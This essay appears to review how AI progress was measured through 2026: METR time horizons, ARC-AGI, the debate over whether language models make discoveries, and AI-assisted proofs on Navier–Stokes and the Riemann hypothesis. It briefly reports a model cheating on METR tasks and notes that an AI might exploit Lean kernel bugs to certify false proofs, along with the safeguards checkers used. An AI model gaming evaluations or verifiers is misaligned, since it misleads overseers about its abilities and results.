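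METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured on the company's own version of the index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

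A critic or forecaster who looks only at the size of training runs would have missed this change. However, the result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that with public models alone, one could still explain the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to sustain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence and that the doubled pace refers to scores on well-specified tests.

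### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure avoids arbitrary units by using human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

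chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

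In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are closer to four months.

By 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

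Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model tries each task once, it has about a 59% chance of solving all five if its true success rate at that length is 90%, and still about an 8% chance if its true rate is only 60%. The human times for long tasks are uncertain too, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

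Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

The growth rate seems more reliable than any particular time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could still bias the growth rate.

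But equal steps on the chart are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this easier range, while the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was above it, so the chart may understate how much models improved after 2024.

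### Tasks that are harder to mark

All of these measures use tasks with clear success criteria. Researchers have begun to test how far the gains carry over to other work, and the early results are much less impressive.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR also added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

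Companies' records of their own work show the same trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

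*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records with the benchmark trend at an 80% success rate. For the same models, Naam calculates that the benchmark trend gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because he converted his benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR measurements. The gap is also smaller at lower success rates. Agents completed almost half of OpenAI's research tasks lasting two to four hours, but Naam's numbers imply that they reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

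This weakens any forecast that simply extends METR's line to tasks lasting months and calls the result AGI. It does not show that progress outside benchmarks has stopped, since OpenAI's figures roughly doubled in seven months.

### How quickly models master a new test

Designers decide how hard a test gets, so a top score reveals little about how much more a model can do. How long models take to master a successor test is more informative, especially if its designers built it to block whatever might have helped models on the old one.

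| Benchmark | Early top score | Later top score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | over four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% (May 2025) | over 90% (July 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | 6 months |

ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence of the three for a general skill. Practice with grid puzzles doesn't teach a model to explore a game whose goal it has to discover, and the scoring penalises brute-force exploration. If earlier gains had come only from practising the puzzle format, models should have struggled with the games for much longer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ARC Prize published 25 of the games and a developer could have built thousands of similar ones for training. Models may also have succeeded sooner partly because companies have become faster at preparing for new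 tests.

FrontierMath Erdős and METR's judgment tasks are now where ARC-AGI-3 was at its launch. Astra's 3% may not show a limit of current methods, since Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, but any argument based on the 97.6% also has to account for the 3%. Newer models may already score differently, since Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

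## 2023 to early 2026: the argument from missing discoveries

FrontierMath Erdős tests whether models can produce results that nobody has yet. Long before such a test existed, people were asking why language models had produced no such results. Patel asked the head of Anthropic this in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast interview from August 2023, and over the next two and a half years critics developed the question into an argument against AGI arriving soon.

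### Patel's question and what it assumes

Patel was thinking of medicine, where someone who remembered the whole literature would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and might see a cure in that connection.

Such connections do exist. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others linked unusually viscous blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn cold and numb. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson, who was not a doctor, suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. Since he found this connection by reading, a model trained on millions of papers should have found many like it.

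This comparison assumes that a model can use its memory as a person does, but a model's knowledge is spread across billions of parameters, and a prompt about one fact may not bring up a related one. There is some evidence that models combine what they have learned. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model further, only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then state that the city was Paris. But people already knew the answer, and the researchers had chosen facts that fitted together.

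A model with a perfect memory would still have to search for useful combinations of facts. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. If a model of Chinchilla's size processed 1,000 tokens for each pair, it would use about 7×10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the compute in the largest known training run. Ten million facts would take a hundred times as much. Nearly all the pairs would be worthless, so the model would also need a good way to recognise the useful ones.

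Swanson also wanted to make a discovery. Chatbots in 2023 only answered the questions users gave them, and few users asked what everyone else had missed.

Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models weren't skilled enough yet and that scaling would change this. He was especially hopeful about biology, where discoveries depend on knowing many facts, and said that models were "just on the cusp" of putting such facts together. But he had no real answer to why their huge advantage in knowledge hadn't already led to discoveries. Models did go on to make discoveries, but the major ones took about three years and were in mathematics.

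### What models might lack

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, argued in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* that better versions of the same models would not be enough to make new discoveries. Wolf had been a straight-A student who could predict his exam questions, but as a doctoral student he found that he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations. He thinks developers are building models with the same strengths and limits.

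Wolf calls what these models do "manifold filling", meaning that they fill the gaps between things people already know. He argues that a breakthrough requires someone to doubt the textbooks, as Copernicus did, or to see a familiar thing as something else. Biologists had long regarded CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. In June, Fortune (2025) reported Wolf making the same point about Go, saying that mastering the rules is impressive but inventing the game was the bigger challenge.

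Wolf's essay combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is Patel's claim that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. The second is about paradigm shifts, which Wolf thinks happen once or twice a year in the whole of science. At that rate, humanity would have produced between two and five from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the date of his essay, so it is hardly surprising that no chatbot produced one. Wolf also expected AI to write a formal proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said in advance that it wouldn't count as a paradigm shift. His second claim is therefore consistent with the mathematical results of 2026, but it never gave much reason to expect that AI would remain unable to make ordinary discoveries.

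In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to identify what is missing. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction works out a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are structurally incapable of the kind of abduction that science needs.

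Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to correct. Einstein started from the thought that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, but he doesn't think it could arrive at those assumptions itself. He suggests giving models simulated worlds in which they can act and observe the results.

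Zahavy's theory has two problems as an explanation for the missing discoveries. First, he writes that the ARC-AGI puzzles already require a form of abduction, because each gives too few examples for statistics to help, and models have since mastered those puzzles. That leaves only his argument about physical imagination, which rests largely on Einstein's descriptions of his own thinking. Second, even if Zahavy is right about relativity, his theory doesn't explain why models had missed much more modest connections like Swanson's, which didn't require physical imagination. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

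### From missing discoveries to AGI

Wolf and Zahavy did not use these arguments to predict when AGI would arrive, but a sceptic in an online forum did in October 2025, putting the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Models had by then written trillions of tokens, and the sceptic claimed that these contained no novel scientific insights. The sceptic also based this estimate on the beliefs that benchmarks rewarded memorisation, that companies were getting little from AI, and that scaling was running out of data.

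Another participant replied that hardly anyone in 2018 would have believed what language models could do seven years later. Even if these models did not lead to AGI, the participant argued, a method that was still obscure could advance as much in the next seven years. As with Orion's disappointing results, a limit on one method counts against near-term AGI only if the alternatives fail too.

A third participant thought that models would soon solve open problems in mathematics by something close to brute force. They would read every paper, translate the results into Lean, collect the open problems and try to chain pieces of old proofs together. He said he would bet a lot of money on seeing this within two years. The sceptic answered that mathematicians were only using models as a search tool. Thirteen months later, mathematicians had used AI to solve hundreds of open problems, though not necessarily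 in the way the third participant had described.

### Disputed examples

Whether models had discovered nothing was debatable even in early 2025. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, claimed that they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. Demski doubted that the number was exactly zero and asked readers for counterexamples.

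He offered a rumour of his own about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. A language model explained what was going wrong and suggested a change that worked. The chemist then searched for the idea online and couldn't find it. If the story is true, it is a small discovery. But chemists presumably don't pass on stories about suggestions that failed, so it doesn't show how often such suggestions work.

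The replies brought up better-known cases. In one, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had praised an idea from OpenAI's o1-pro for keeping immune cells from becoming exhausted when they fight tumours. But he was also an enthusiastic early tester for OpenAI, and no one in the discussion could point to an experiment that had confirmed the idea.

Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, had a stronger claim to a discovery. It gave the microbiologist José Penadés five hypotheses about how bacteria become superbugs, and one matched a result that his team had reached but not yet published. But a commenter found that the team had published a related finding earlier and had included it in the system's input. Penadés had also chosen a question that he knew had a good answer. The more interesting hypothesis was one his team had never considered, but they had only begun to investigate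 it.

In a mathematics paper, Ghrist, Gould and Lopez credited language models with an interesting conjecture and a clearer proof than their own. But the mathematicians had proved the conjecture first, and they had picked the good proof out of many bad ones.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The best-documented example was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. It pairs a language model with a program that checks the model's work:

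1. A person writes a program that scores any proposed solution, and supplies a simple first attempt.
2. FunSearch puts some of the best attempts so far into a prompt and asks the model to write a better one.
3. The scoring program runs the new attempt. If it works, FunSearch stores it with its score.
4. The process repeats, up to millions of times. FunSearch develops several groups of programs separately, so that an early success doesn't crowd out other approaches.

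DeepMind tried this with FunSearch on the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each of n dimensions, without any three of them lying on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 3^8, or 6,561, points. Mathematicians had found a set of 496, and FunSearch found one of 512. The language model wrote a short function that ranked the points, and a fixed program then added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The result was easy to check, because any two points determine the third point on their line, and a set of 512 points has only about 131,000 pairs.

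AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on the same principle but uses stronger models and can rewrite whole programs. Its most famous result was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or square tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the four-by-four case with 49. Mathematicians soon pointed to a method from 1970 that needs only 46, but that method fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger ones. DeepMind also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that it matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

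These results were new, so "precisely zero" was too strong, at least for systems that included a language model. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Goedecke was unimpressed by such systems because they seemed too much like random search. A random number generator connected to a program that recognises primes will find primes, but nobody would call the generator a mathematician.

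This comparison understates the language model's contribution. About one in every 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime, so random guessing works well. Almost no random strings of characters are valid programs, and far fewer would build a record cap set. The model wrote candidates good enough that a few in several million succeeded. Goedecke's objection is stronger against the claim that such systems have ideas of their own, since people chose the problem and wrote the scoring program. Zahavy similarly says that AlphaEvolve optimises within a fixed framework and needs a score to guide it. Neither system had noticed a connection between two fields, which was what Patel had asked about.

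### The Erdős claim of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site marked a problem as open, it meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, called the episode embarrassing.

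The search was useful because a solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper about something else, and finding it requires recognising the same problem in different words. Swanson had needed a similar skill to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. But human mathematicians had produced all ten solutions, so none of them was an AI discovery.

Later that month, Wyeth listed four reasons why stories about language models proving important conjectures had kept disappointing him. The model might only have written code that enumerated cases or improved a numerical bound. An expert might have guided it so closely that it was unclear which of them was leading the work. The result might already be known, or people might immediately prove or improve it independently. Finally, the result might not matter to anyone.

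Most of these are good reasons for caution, but some would also disqualify human work. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and mathematicians came to accept the proof as a major result. Two people can also make the same discovery independently. Weil's announcement overcounted AI's discoveries, but a sceptic who applies all four tests to AI and not to people will undercount them.

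### Agreeing on what counts

RAND's June 2025 commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* had predicted disputes like these. It responded to a claim by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that o3 and o4-mini were the first models that top scientists credited with good and useful novel ideas.

"Novel" is a weak requirement, because anyone can combine known facts into a correct statement that nobody has bothered to make. Finding one that matters is harder, and researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. Credit is also hard to assign, because a scientist who has spent weeks discussing a problem with a model may not be able to say afterwards whether the idea came from the model.

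RAND also distinguishes computational discoveries from conceptual ones. A computational discovery solves a well-defined problem by calculation, as DeepMind's AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold had already won its creators a Nobel Prize, so the argument from missing discoveries never applied to AI as a whole. A conceptual discovery, such as natural selection, gives people an idea they can understand and build on. RAND had found no example of one from a language model, and suggested that pure mathematics might be the easiest place to start because a computer can verify a proof.

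It nevertheless predicted that AI's contributions would remain ambiguous for several years and that an indisputable one was unlikely to come soon. In mathematics, that forecast proved wrong in less than a year and a half. Checking proofs in Lean removed most of the doubt about whether they were correct, and the importance of solving famous open problems was not in dispute because mathematicians had agreed that they mattered long before any AI solved them. Few other sciences have a comparable list of questions whose answers a computer can check.

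### Explanations compatible with AGI soon

Someone who expected AGI soon could accept that models had discovered nothing important by 2025 and still deny that this showed a lasting limit. They could argue this in several ways, which led to different predictions.

The simplest explanation was that nobody had asked the models for discoveries. The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that models had probably made new connections already and "we just haven't asked them", though by February 2025 he wrote on Marginal Revolution that this was less clear. If he had been right, existing models would have started making discoveries as soon as people asked better questions. By 2025, tens of millions of people had made serious use of chatbots, so a lack of questions seems unlikely to have been the whole problem.

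In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern attributed language models' lack of discoveries to the absence of background thinking. People keep thinking about what they know while they rest or do something else, and occasionally have a new idea. A language model does nothing between prompts, and its parameters stay fixed, so it can't learn from its own thoughts. Gwern knew of no person with comparable amnesia who had ever produced a major new idea.

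Gwern proposed a loop that would repeatedly pick two stored facts at random, ask a model to look for a deep connection between them, and have a second model critique the result. Good ideas would go back into the store, and each one added to a store of a million would create a million new pairs. The loop relies on ideas usually being easier to judge than to come up with, much as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to think of one. Gwern guessed that it might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

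The critic is the weak point, because a model can easily rate an idea's novelty from 1 to 10, but it would have taken a clinical trial to show that fish oil helped. If background thinking were essential, models that only respond to requests would still have discovered nothing. But the mathematical results of 2026 came largely from people giving models a particular problem, so at least in mathematics, a model can make discoveries without daydreaming if a person supplies the question. Gwern's explanation may still be right about discoveries that begin with a question nobody has asked.

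Another explanation was that models lacked the time and tools to do research. In the 2023 interview, Amodei had said that long tasks would depend on reinforcement learning. Goedecke considered whether big ideas come from experiments, which a chatbot can't perform, or whether nobody had built the software to draw good ideas out of a model, as many companies had done for programming. He thought mathematics was the strongest counterexample to the first possibility, because it needs no laboratory and models had still produced nothing interesting there.

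But mathematics does need long stretches of work. When Patel's question circulated again in early 2025, o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes on METR's software tasks. A system like that would rarely have completed a project that takes a mathematician weeks. This explanation predicted that discoveries would begin as models learned to work for longer, and that they would come first in fields where a computer can do the work and check the answer. Events have matched this explanation better than the others. It also predicts progress in theoretical subjects that need no laboratory but whose results are harder to check, and there the evidence is much less clear.

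Models may also have been contributing already, with their users getting the credit. One reply to Demski described a model suggesting many half-formed ideas and a mathematician selecting and developing the good ones. If people give the human all the credit until a model can do the whole job alone, that model will look like a sudden jump in ability. But a large hidden contribution should still raise the total number of discoveries. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a rise in public records. By August 2026, it had found a sharp rise for software security flaws, a smaller one for mathematics, and no dramatic change in the discovery of better solutions to optimisation problems. Companies may also have kept some discoveries secret.

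Finally, discoveries are rare for people too. This is a good answer to anyone who expected a chatbot to match Einstein, and it implied that small results would appear well before large ones, as they did with FunSearch. But it doesn't answer Patel well, because he had asked only for what a moderately intelligent person with an enormous memory would notice.

Wyeth gave up his conclusion about AGI before he gave up the premise that language models lacked original insights. In late 2025 he still saw no very convincing ones, but he had come to think that companies could consistently turn money into new capabilities. In early 2026 he lost a bet against such rapid progress when Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than he had expected, and he wrote that he now considered very short timelines more likely than not.

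## May to November 2026: the mathematical results

When Wyeth changed his mind in early 2026, no language model had solved a well-known open problem. OpenAI announced the first such result on 20 May. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős found that a grid on a carefully chosen scale gives slightly more, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any fixed ε above zero, the count should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε, arrangements of arbitrarily many points exceed the bound.

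Nature's *AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge* reports that the model solved the problem after a single prompt from OpenAI's mathematicians. One interpretation collected in Improve the News Foundation's *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* is that the model linked discrete geometry with algebraic number theory in a way specialists had not explored for decades. If so, this is close to the kind of connection Patel asked about in 2023, except that people chose the problem.

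Mathematicians have since built on the disproof, which suggests that they trust it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that do so. One of them shows that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. It was co-written by Thomas Bloom, who had criticised OpenAI's Erdős claim in 2025.

The same summer announcement presented ten more results by an early version of Astra, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. All ten concerned problems where nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI says the model came up with the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalised each one in Lean.

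### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as air and water. For a long time nobody knew whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly could reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Real fluids consist of atoms and can't do this, so the answer has no immediate practical use. The Clay Mathematics Institute nevertheless made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for solving each.

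Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed much of the approach that led to a solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combined them into a new solution that blows up. The equations can include an outside force, such as a propeller stirring the fluid. The prize rules require this force to be smooth, but combining the layers produced a force that wasn't, even though each layer's own force was smooth. The remaining problem was to find layers that produced a blow-up and kept the combined force smooth.

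OpenAI announced on 8 September that its agents had done this. About 10,000 of them, running on an internal model more capable than Astra, worked for 88 hours and sent each other almost 5 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean. The agents completed the last step of an approach that people had developed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

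The agents may also have had indirect help. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on closely related equations, using models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from the pair's work. OpenAI said it had not looked at their data, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Sam Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different. Even if Buckmaster's suspicion is right, the agents could not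 simply have copied the answer, because the pair had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, Understanding AI reports. Few people noticed, because Alpöge released the Riemann proof the same day.

### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop". They came from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while The Next Web reported 722 papers. The most likely reason for the difference is that a single result can take up more than one paper. Withdrawals could also explain some of the gap.

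Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but that authors had retracted several without one. The headline number is therefore an upper limit on how many of the results are both new and correct, and it is a poor guide to how many matter.

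A much smaller result from the same week is more useful for measuring progress. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, had spent decades on the question of whether you can go through every arrangement of a row of coloured objects exactly once, apart from a few unavoidable detours, by swapping one pair of neighbours at a time. Working closely with AI models, he reached a proof of about 150 pages. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) reports that in September he then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start from scratch, without showing it the long proof. Within a few hours it had two new core ideas, and the resulting proof takes fewer than 30 pages. Verhoeff had tried the same thing in March and got nothing useful.

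### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a number near x has roughly a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million gives about 78,627. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann's own version of the hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of a function called zeta all lie on one line.

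Mathematicians were far from proving this. They could not even rule out errors that grow almost as fast as n. In the autumn, AI produced a proof that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line, which means the error can grow no faster than about n^(7/8). For n = 10^24, that allows an error of about 10^21, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10^12. Aaronson considered the weaker result enough for most of the consequences in number theory.

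Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the full hypothesis in August. Claude failed, but it produced a partial result as a by-product and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge was one of the two people who checked it.

### Alpöge's part and Claude's

Alpöge described the work in a four-page note, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with one of OpenAI's results, so a rival company's model provided a starting point for the work.

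The plan was to adapt an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, he constructed a polynomial that is zero many times at each solution, as x² is zero twice at x = 0. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If the degree is 1,000 and every solution accounts for ten zeros, there can be at most 100 solutions. More repeats for the same degree give a tighter limit.

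Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. In his note, Alpöge proposes a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, in which each link takes the place of one repeat. He says he found the right setting for this by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. For primes up to X, Claude's answer was √X links, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that many such moments followed and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

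This account comes from one of the participants, who works for Anthropic, the company that sells the model, and published it the day after the company's stock market debut. It is also provisional. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* mentions a footnote in which Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the documents contain no procedure that an ordinary subscriber could follow to reproduce the result.

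Most outsiders believe both contributed a lot. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a blog post that reprints much of the New York Times report.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files instead of a conventional proof. Nobody could read that much, but Lean lets people verify a proof without following it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why this is less circular than it sounds. The kernel applies fixed logical rules and has nothing in common with a language model. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages,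 and these versions are unlikely to share a bug.

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* goes through the answers for this one:

1. Is the statement the right one? Alpöge used a one-line definition of the hypothesis that other people had already put into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
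2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it, and a rebuild on an isolated machine at MIT matched the original byte for byte.
3. Does it prove exactly that statement? A comparison tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, confirmed that it does.
4. Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Several independent checkers accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

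The fourth question is serious because, as Aaronson points out, past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug to "prove" something false. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two ways the checkers reduced this risk. They worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

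On 21 November, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics, backed a joint statement certifying both the wording of the hypothesis and its proof. They wrote that they had "full confidence" that it was correct. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A claimed refutation spread widely on social media, but Singal (2026) reported in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* on 2 December that the experts thought everything had held up.

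The files also contain a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Many published theorems were proved on the assumption that this version is true, and they now hold without that assumption.

### A verified proof without an explanation

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports. Rubinstein has posted a draft that explains the methods to colleagues, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), but by December no journal had published a complete human-readable account. The 250,000-page length that many newspapers reported for a written version was a joke, for which Alpöge has apologised.

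The Clay Institute has not decided what to do about the prize. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told the BBC that the rules date from before AI. The rules require that a solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved two days after the announcement. No journal article had appeared by December 2026, so the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028 under its current rules.

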